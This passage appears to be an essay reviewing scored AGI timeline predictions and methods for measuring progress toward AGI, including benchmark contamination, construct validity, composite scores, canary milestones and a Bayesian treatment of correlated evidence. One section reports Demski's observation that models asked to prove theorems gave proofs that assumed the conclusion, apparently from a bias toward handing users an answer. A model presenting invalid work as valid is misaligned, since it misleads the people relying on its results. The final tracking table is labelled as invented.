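The clearest case comes from Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. In a comment on Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), he said he thought agency was LLMs' great weakness, since Claude had made terrible decisions running a small vending machine business and models were still struggling with Pokémon. If competent agency appeared, he would put at least 75% on short timelines. When someone asked whether messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week would count, Wyeth said that horizons of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough. In another 2025 post, he suspected that much recent progress was illusory and that METR's measurements would show this before measured task horizons reached 8 hours.

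Late in 2025 Wyeth wrote that he had underestimated reasoning models, and after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, he conceded a bet to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected rapid progress. He conceded even though METR's margin of error extended below 8 hours and its tasks are tidier than the "realistic" ones he had specified. He now thought very short timelines more likely than not and began moving to research that could produce results sooner, though he said the METR score wasn't his main reason for changing his mind.

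#### Ruthenis and the exception for mathematics

The record of *A Bear Case* is more mixed. In March 2025 Ruthenis expected LLMs to become very useful tools but not AGI, and the probability of every other view to "evaporate" by the end of the year. That September, in a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he was surer than ever that LLMs wouldn't scale to AGI. But he still gave about a 20% chance that they would become a transformative technology or cause a catastrophe, so he had not ruled out the other possibilities.

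He also predicted that reports of AI models innovating on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked. Some 2025 cases supported him. In one, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew was ready to be solved, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. The prediction failed in mathematics in May 2026 with the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

Ruthenis had made one exception in advance. He didn't expect LLMs to solve mathematics, but wrote that if they did, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions". He did not define "solve". *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a 2025 post about the same question, defines it as LLMs becoming superhuman at determining whether conjectures are true. Now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved, LLMs are at least most of the way to meeting that definition.

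In a later post in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis accepts that current methods can produce hackers, AI researchers and "workmanlike" mathematicians far beyond human level, with effects perhaps as large as the industrial revolution's. But he calls the AI results in mathematics, including the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, "conceptually stale" because they assemble known pieces by known approaches. His best argument is that new concepts can be small, so if producing them only took more of the same ability, he would expect an LLM to have produced a minor one before it managed something as big as Navier–Stokes.

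He already doubted in the 2025 post that faster checking of conjectures would bring new paradigms, even in mathematics, so he did not invent this distinction to explain away the result. But he goes too far in claiming that there has been approximately no new evidence since 2022 that LLMs could lead to runaway progress. His theory led him to expect that LLMs would not solve mathematics, and they have come close, which has to count against the theory to some extent.

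One participant in the discussion suggested recognising new concepts by how hard they are for other experts to absorb. They said that experts need weeks of confusion to absorb great work by the best mathematicians and come away with new ways of thinking, but that experts with the right background can follow an LLM's proof at once. The Riemann proof is hard to judge this way, because its length alone would keep experts from following it at once. The same participant shares many of Ruthenis's doubts, but suspected that if they had written down predictions in 2021 about LLMs in mathematics and hacking, those predictions would have done badly. They found it hard to turn a theory of what LLMs lack into a list of things LLMs will never do.

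Ruthenis has tried to make such a list. When a reader of *A Bear Case* asked what would change his mind, he linked to one, which a critic summarised as finishing Pokémon at the first attempt, solving coding, or making people superfluous for decisions. In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo he had named the invention of a new field of science. He later added a measurable sign, a model that meets three conditions:

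- The difficulty of the research problems it can solve keeps rising, practically without limit, as it thinks for longer.
- Longer thinking helps much more than making many attempts at once. Otherwise a model could pass by trying thousands of times and giving its most common answer.
- It needs hardly any more human attention as it thinks for longer.

Models have since finished several Pokémon games, with varying amounts of help from the software around them. Nobody seems to have measured the three conditions together. The Erdős proof fits the third condition, since the model worked alone after people chose the problem, but the Riemann proof needed an expert's guidance.

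#### Benson-Tilsen's three years

In a 2023 discussion, Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within about 10 to 15 years. He also roughly agreed, allowing for some marginal cases, when someone inferred that he expected no language model to produce a new concept that a field widely adopted within three years. Three years have passed without a clear example. In the same discussion, he said he would be fairly impressed by an LLM that could recognise valid proofs in reasonable generality. Systems that write long, correct proofs of new theorems have largely met that less demanding test.

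By 2025 he was asking why success on a growing range of tasks should lead anyone to expect success on truly creative ones. His opponent in that debate, Abram Demski, gave rapidly self-improving general AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2029. Demski admitted that when he asked LLMs to prove new theorems, their proofs typically assumed the conclusion, and that newer models only made the error harder to spot. He thought better training could fix this, because the models seemed able to recognize a valid step but were too strongly biased toward giving the user an answer. The proofs of 2026 support Demski's view that the failure was temporary, but they don't show whether he was right about the cause.

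#### Failures that developers can fix

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI* (April 2025), Kaj Sotala described simple problems that the models of the time failed to solve. He also said that later success on those problems wouldn't change his mind, since developers could fix each failure after reading about it. That is a reasonable precaution against training on the examples, but it means the examples can't test his conclusion.

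In 2023, Jessica Taylor asked for a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and two where a word appears three times in a row. She thought LLMs might manage that exact request by 2025 but would probably still fail a similar one that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she judged this prediction wrong and said she had underestimated LLMs, especially reasoning models.

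A participant in Benson-Tilsen's debate with Demski compared this pattern to whack-a-mole, since critics name a flaw, developers fix it, and another appears. The participant argued that only a full theory of intelligence could justify confidence that the flaws will run out. Demski replied that developers can fail as often as they like and try again, and that they don't need to fix every flaw, because AI systems only have to become good enough at AI research to help find the rest.

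*My AI Predictions for 2027* bases its predictions on the claim that LLMs have improved greatly at "shallow" thinking but not much at "deep" thinking about new problems. It predicted that AI wouldn't generate important scientific breakthroughs, and its author later explained that a breakthrough counts only if the AI makes it by itself. If the AI doesn't also have to choose the problem, the Erdős counterexample meets that condition and the prediction has failed a year early.

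#### The wager between Marcus and Brundage

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* criticizes people who say LLMs will never do something that the next version then does, and gives the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as an example. Later, in December 2024, Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting written proofs into a form a computer can check.

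Three tasks are much harder to judge. They are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage needs at least one of these to win, because the other seven tasks aren't enough. He stands to lose $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, so the bet is worthwhile for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20 ÷ 22, or about 91%.

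The bet is still open. Astra's play in unfamiliar games and the millions of lines of Lean suggest that at least two of the seven are within reach. The mathematics of 2026 may also persuade judges that AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery. They would still have to decide whether it shifted a paradigm, which Ruthenis disputes.

### Predictions of rapid progress

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are among the easiest to check. In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 16 hours after a year. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Within weeks she thought this was much too conservative, and by June METR could no longer find an upper limit for the horizon of the strongest model it tested. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics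 journal in 2026. By the summer she thought this prediction had failed too, although the case was more ambiguous on a closer look, as she explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

METR's own staff were also cautious. In an informal poll of about a dozen, the average answer was a 68% chance of a horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance of one above 32 hours. They recognized that the question might have no clear answer, because METR had too few long tasks.

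Broader predictions have done worse. Mowshowitz reports that in August 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "powerful AI" would be buildable by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027. Anthropic uses the phrase for a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the company's forecast checkable and gave it about a 6% chance. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the mathematical part looks good, but OpenAI's agents recently finished fewer than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. A strict judge would probably score Clark's prediction as a miss, though the word "buildable" makes that hard to prove because a company can always say it could have built the system.

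*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions. It rates three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Kokotajlo and others have compared events with their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over its own research. Company revenue had reached about 80% of what they predicted for that point, but the speed-up that AI gives to AI research was only 17% of what they predicted.

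The table applies the same standard to the predictions that are definite enough to score, along with some that are still open.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyeth, 2025 | METR's horizons will expose illusory progress before 8 hours | Wrong, and he changed his mind |
| Ruthenis, 2025 | Reports of autonomous AI innovation will prove misleading | Wrong in mathematics; he changed his view of AI's abilities but not of AGI |
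| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | No widely adopted AI-made concept within three years | Right so far |
| Taylor, 2023 | Models will fail a simple word puzzle or something close to it in 2025 | Wrong, by her own account |
| Cotra, 2026 | A horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Almost certainly too low |
| Clark, 2025 | Powerful AI buildable by the end of 2026 | Probably wrong on a strict reading |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A large speed-up of AI research by 2026 | Well behind schedule |
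| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI by 2027 | Open |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

Many forecasters on both sides underestimated progress on well-defined tasks. Those who expected rapid progress also expected success on these tasks to lead sooner than it did to a general AI worker or a much faster research lab. The sample is small and includes only people who were willing to be specific, and some rows overlap because one advance in reasoning models proved several forecasts wrong.

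### When it is fair to move the goalposts

Critics accuse sceptics of demanding a new proof of intelligence whenever AI meets the old one. The sceptics reply that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, and the history of computer chess supports them. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second.

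Bayes' rule shows how much of this reply to accept. Suppose a sceptic gives a system a 5% chance of having general intelligence and is 90% sure that a certain task needs it. A generally intelligent system would pass 80% of the time. A system without it can pass only if the sceptic is wrong about the task, and would then do so half the time, which comes to 5% overall. If the system passes, the probability that it has general intelligence becomes

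(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

The sceptic's confidence that the task needs general intelligence should also fall, from 90% to about 41%. Someone who gives up that belief but keeps their estimate for the system at 5% has moved the goalposts.

Hofstadter's readers could reasonably return to a low estimate of Deep Blue's understanding because they knew how it chose its moves and could see that it had no other abilities. Nobody can explain in comparable detail how an LLM proves a new theorem, and the same models also write programs and play unfamiliar games. A sceptic who says that mathematics turned out not to need understanding should explain what the models used instead and, on that basis, predict another task they will fail.

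*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* predicted that models would be only somewhat better in two years, and used Deep Blue to argue that a high score on one test isn't general intelligence. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is now 95.8%. If that score is dismissed as another Deep Blue, the 3% can't have meant much either. Passing a test may reasonably be weaker evidence for general intelligence than failing it is against, but it is still some evidence.

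People who expect AGI soon can also revise their predictions after the fact, by relaxing the definition or postponing the date. Steve Newman's *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, including any new jobs. By that definition AGI has plainly not arrived, although by a looser one it may have. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* points out that some people who now predict AGI soon made similar predictions before and were wrong. The sceptics' dates have moved as well. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes how much shorter even "long" timelines have become since the years before ChatGPT.

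### Signs that arrive too late

The critic who summarised Ruthenis's list complained that Ruthenis would change his mind only once LLMs were already AGI. Kokotajlo had raised the same problem earlier, arguing that if people wait for AI to invent a field of science, they probably won't have much time left to respond. He suggested a more modest sign, that he could give an agent his notes for a research project, talk to it for 20 minutes a day, and get back finished experiments and a written report. Ruthenis replied that this would be some evidence that AI can speed up research, but that a model could manage any task of fixed length with templates it had learned in training.

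Another participant defended the late signs. Chess and the Turing test were once supposed to be early signs of AGI, but AI passed both without becoming AGI, so the remaining tests are naturally close to AGI itself. The participant thought we may not be able to tell that AGI is imminent until the last moment, because we don't understand intelligence well enough to know what comes just before it.

Forecasters face a trade-off, since a sign that only AGI could produce gives no warning and an earlier one is easier to produce without AGI. But they can use several signs together. Four early signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 3⁴, or 81, if they are independent, and even if they overlap a good deal, they can justify preparing before any of them is conclusive. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* recommends milestones of this kind, specific abilities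 on the way to AGI that give notice before an outright alarm. Wyeth's 8 to 16 hours was one such milestone. It was far short of AGI, but he thought it meant something, and he changed his plans while there was still time to act on them.

The events of 2026 also cast doubt on whether anyone knows which signs come last. In an earlier discussion, one reader objected to using new insights as a sign, because so few people ever produce any that AI would have to be very close to AGI before it could. AI then produced major mathematical results while OpenAI's agents were still failing most of the company's complex coding tasks on inference. A sign that seems late may come before an ordinary one, such as reliably doing a junior employee's job for a month.

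Ruthenis also proposed looking at the shape of a trend, which avoids having to guess the order. Kokotajlo expected METR's horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, because a system with a general ability to stay on track should eventually handle tasks of any length. Ruthenis agreed that this was likely if LLMs were on course for AGI. If they only approximated it, he thought the horizon might keep doubling at the same rate for as long as developers kept increasing their investment. Horizons have since doubled faster than they did before 2024, which fits Kokotajlo's expectation. But growth is only faster than exponential if the doubling rate keeps rising, and METR's tasks are now too short to show whether it will.

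None of these signs would help if AGI came from an approach other than LLMs. Ruthenis expects such an approach to succeed within roughly 5 to 15 years of 2025, possibly in a small start-up, and fears that disaster would follow within a year. In that case, LLMs could make steady, unremarkable progress on every measure until shortly before AGI arrived.

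## How to track the signs over time

Tracking progress requires repeating a measurement for years, not just taking it once to check a prediction. Few tests stay informative that long, so forecasters also need to know when to stop relying on a test and how to compare new systems with old ones after replacing it.

### Why a sign loses its value

Test questions can leak into training data. Models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, the school word problems that GSM-Symbolic turned into templates. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) concludes that leaked questions have likely helped raise GSM8K scores over the years. It also describes a way that scores can rise more slowly without a leak. Researchers keep the techniques that raise their scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, so the surviving techniques suit that benchmark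 in particular.

Developers also train towards tests, sometimes on purpose. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write that companies, which they don't name, sometimes "juice" their numbers with training data very similar or identical to the test. In one documented case of heavy training on a benchmark's material, which may not have been deliberate, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without having been given it.

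Finally, scores reach the ceiling. Four leading models now have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer rank them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI as advancing faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating it.

Leaked test questions and training aimed at the test make a pass weaker evidence of understanding, moving its likelihood ratio towards 1. Once every leading model passes a test, a forecaster learns nothing new about progress from another pass, even if the ratio hasn't changed.

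### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

A test can also be a poor measure from the start. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim. To see how seriously researchers take it, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new LLM benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and divided them among 29 expert reviewers.

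About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, 32.4% included a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Questions borrowed from human exams cause other problems. For example, AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well it handles awkward numbers.

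The review's percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies and institutes publish outside the conferences.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from two bias benchmarks should be more similar to each other than to rankings from a reasoning benchmark. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, failed this check, because its rankings were closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

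One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which one is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly. BBQ's accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only improved at reasoning.

### Composite scores

Hendrycks and colleagues combine many tests into one AGI score. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the score is the sum.

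| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI score** | **27%** | **57%** |

Within each ability, evaluators award points for narrower skills. General knowledge has five areas worth 2 points each, and speed has ten skills worth 1 point each. Both models earned their 3 points for speed by reading, writing and doing arithmetic quickly.

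*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed this list in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the abilities on which a system does badly. Evaluators grade the skills by hand with the best tests available, which protects the score if any single dataset leaks. But two evaluators can reach different totals, so a rise of a few points might only reflect a change of evaluator.

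In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, took its scores from the same table. The mathematical results of 2026 would not raise the mathematics score, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points.

A newer model could improve most on long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) still treats continual learning as a primary bottleneck on the way to AGI. Before scoring a model's memory, an evaluator would have to decide whether saved notes count. Hendrycks and colleagues call substitutes like very long inputs "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is.

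They also warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90% and still be unable to store a single new memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix this by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores as percentages. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak abilities count for more, and at p = 0 it gives the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. Fourati averages the results for p from −1 to 1. This cuts GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% (a point above the published figure) to 24%.

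The idea is reasonable, but a score of zero is hard to handle because it makes the whole product zero. Fourati therefore replaces the zero with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Using 1% instead would give a mean of about 39%, so an arbitrary choice about one ability can more than double the result.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on that test, and few people would conclude that it is 96% of the way to AGI, so the match was probably a coincidence.

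### Levels, profiles and indices

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels for rating AI systems by performance and generality. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems from about 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below "Competent".

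The levels are too coarse to show gradual progress. A system that climbed from the 50th percentile to the 89th would stay at "Competent". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticize the scheme for treating every system as either narrow or general, and that they propose five degrees of generality instead. The levels are also designed to leave out how a system does its tasks, so they are of little use to someone who holds a model-based account of understanding.

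Google DeepMind's later framework would produce a more detailed profile. Burnell and Kelly (2026) introduced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, writing that researchers lack empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. According to a summary by Endigest, it covers ten abilities, including attention, learning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of people, then report where each system falls in the human range. The company also offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of five of the abilities.

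Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a capability index that avoids the ceiling of any single test. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark depends on how far the model's capability, C, exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a measures how sharply scores rise with capability. To take invented numbers, let a be 1, and let an easy benchmark have difficulty 0 and a hard one difficulty 4. An old model with capability 0 scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 2% on the hard one. A new model with capability 4 scores 98% and 50%. Neither benchmark measures both models well, but models in between get useful scores on both and so connect the two scales. Genewein and colleagues call this method, known as benchmark stitching, a sound framework for extrapolating capabilities.

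The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings, as long as researchers keep adding harder ones. But leaked benchmark questions will inflate it, and it can't measure an ability that none of the benchmarks tests, so a model might gain lasting memory, for example, without changing the index.

Government testers can keep their questions private for several years. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests the institute has run since November 2023 and finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. The institute's tests focus on national security and public safety, so they cover only part of what AGI requires.

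### Expert panels and canary milestones

A standing panel asks the same experts questions at regular intervals, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since 2025. It can detect changes that no benchmark covers. Keeping the same members also prevents a change in membership from being mistaken for a change of opinion. But the experts read much of the same news, so a hundred of them may all be reacting to one result.

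Another weakness of surveys about dates, according to Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021), is that they show how much experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds. The paper suggests looking instead for milestones whose arrival would make many others likely. It calls these canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

The method starts with interviews in which experts describe the limits of current systems. Researchers turn each limit into a milestone. The experts then draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is the only route to an important later one.

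For example, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about the obstacles to human-level AI, and themselves drew the arrows between those obstacles. They found three candidates to track. The first was flexible memory, which they thought would make continual learning possible. The second was the ability to separate the features of a situation and recombine them, which they thought underlay grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory. The third was the use of concepts for things nobody can see directly, such as intentions.

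Developments since then have tested this map a little. On the map, proving major theorems and having lasting memory depend on the same underlying ability, yet AI systems can now do the first and are still weak at the second. The map could still be right, because one ability can make another possible without guaranteeing it. But a forecaster who watched only for flexible memory would have had no warning of AI's mathematical results in 2026.

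Cremer and Whittlestone accept that a wrong map could waste attention, and that a good one might speed up AI by showing researchers where to work. They would rather investigate some false alarms than miss a real warning, so they favour a low threshold for calling something a canary. Their approach also relies on people having enough time to respond after a canary appears.

### Whether a bad measure is worse than none

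Some critics argue that a bad measure of a vague concept is worse than no measure. If psychologists defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day, they would understand happiness less well than before. AGI is a vague concept. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from intelligence about as flexible and reliable as a human's to outperforming the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A published bias score from BBQ can also do harm, because it gives the impression that someone has checked the model for bias.

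Still, nobody can track a concept without measuring it somehow, and governments and companies will make decisions about AI either way. Cremer and Whittlestone think that without a shared map, even an imperfect one, people will realistically rely on their own guesses, which will be wrong more often.

The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, offers some support for this reply. It adds up five simple observations, including heart rate and breathing. It is useful even though it doesn't define health and, as Desai and colleagues note, its parts need not correlate with one another. But doctors can check the score against what later happens to the babies. An AI measure deserves similar trust only if it predicts other results, such as how well systems will do in real jobs or on next year's unfamiliar tests.

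The objection is strongest against measures with ambitious names. Saying that a system beat human beginners at a new board game is a much smaller claim than saying it has fluid intelligence, and people can agree on whether the system won without agreeing on what intelligence is.

### An illustrative tracking record

The panel and figures in the following example record are invented. In January 2027, a panel of optimists and sceptics wants to find out whether a system has a general ability to learn and apply unfamiliar rules or relies on a large stock of templates. The panel agrees on every entry before seeing any results.

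| Sign | Test date | Threshold for a pass | Human baseline | Private test set | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves altered problems | February 2027 | Excess drop below 5 points | 200 adults with pencil and paper | 1,000 problems | 2 |
| Wins a new board game | April 2027 | Wins 60% of 400 games | 50 beginners with equal practice | One game with secret rules | 3 |
| Finds the laws of invented worlds | June 2027 | Matches the students' pass rate | 40 physics students | 30 worlds | 4 |
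| Repairs late errors in long tasks | August 2027 | Matches the engineers' repair rate | 30 engineers | 60 tasks with planted errors | 3 |
| Learns a company's methods | October 2027 | Improves as fast as new employees | 20 new employees | 100 new cases | 3 |

The panel thinks a system that understands would pass each test 90% of the time, so a ratio of 3 for the board game means the panel gives a pattern-matcher a 30% chance of passing. The record should also include the ratio for a failure, which for the board game is 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or 1 to 7.

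The testers can't use the same private questions forever, because every question they send to a commercial model reaches the company that runs it. Bean and colleagues recommend holding some questions back for later. The panel should also agree on new ratios each year, in case developers have begun training on similar tasks.

### How correlated signs inflate the conclusion

Suppose the system passes all five tests, and a forecaster began with a 10% probability that it understands, or odds of 1 to 9. If the forecaster treats the signs as independent, the combined ratio is

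2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 216

The odds become 216 to 9, which is a probability of 96%.

But one cause could explain all five passes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pattern-matcher's developer has trained it on so much similar material that it passes each test 90% of the time, just as a system that understands would. Without that training it passes less often, for example 15% of the time on the board game. Its overall chance on the board game is still 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30, so the ratio in the table is still right. If the same holds for the other tests, the chances of passing all five are

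system that understands: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590

pattern-matcher: 0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × (0.34 × 0.15 × 0.06 × 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.118

The combined ratio is 0.590 ÷ 0.118, or about 5, and the probability that the system understands is 36% instead of 96%. The ratio was already 4.9 after the first three tests, so the last two added almost nothing. More tests of this kind could never raise the ratio above 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, because the 20% chance of shared training would remain.

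Real benchmarks are also correlated. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed as closely across the two types as within each type. They also found that benchmarks scored by an LLM resembled one another more than benchmarks measuring the same concept did, so the panel should use different scoring methods for its five tests.

The forecaster can safely multiply the ratios if results on the five tests are correlated only because some models understand and others don't. Multiplying is wrong if the results are still correlated among pattern-matchers alone, or among systems that understand. Desai and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, and they point out that a single general ability may drive scores on many benchmarks.

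If the panel can't identify the shared cause, it can use a cruder correction:

corrected ratio = (product of the ratios)^(1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

where n is the number of signs and ρ is the average correlation between them among systems of the same kind. With five signs and a ρ of 0.6, the product of 216 shrinks to about 4.9. With a ρ of 0.2 it shrinks to about 20, which would give a probability of 69%. The formula is exact only for bell-shaped scores with equal correlations, so for tests with a pass or fail result it is a rough guide.

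The panel would learn more by investigating the shared cause than by adding a sixth test. Suppose an audit of the training data cut the chance of shared training from 20% to 2% and left the other pass rates unchanged. The same five passes would then have a combined ratio of about 50, and the probability that the system understands would rise from 36% to 85%.
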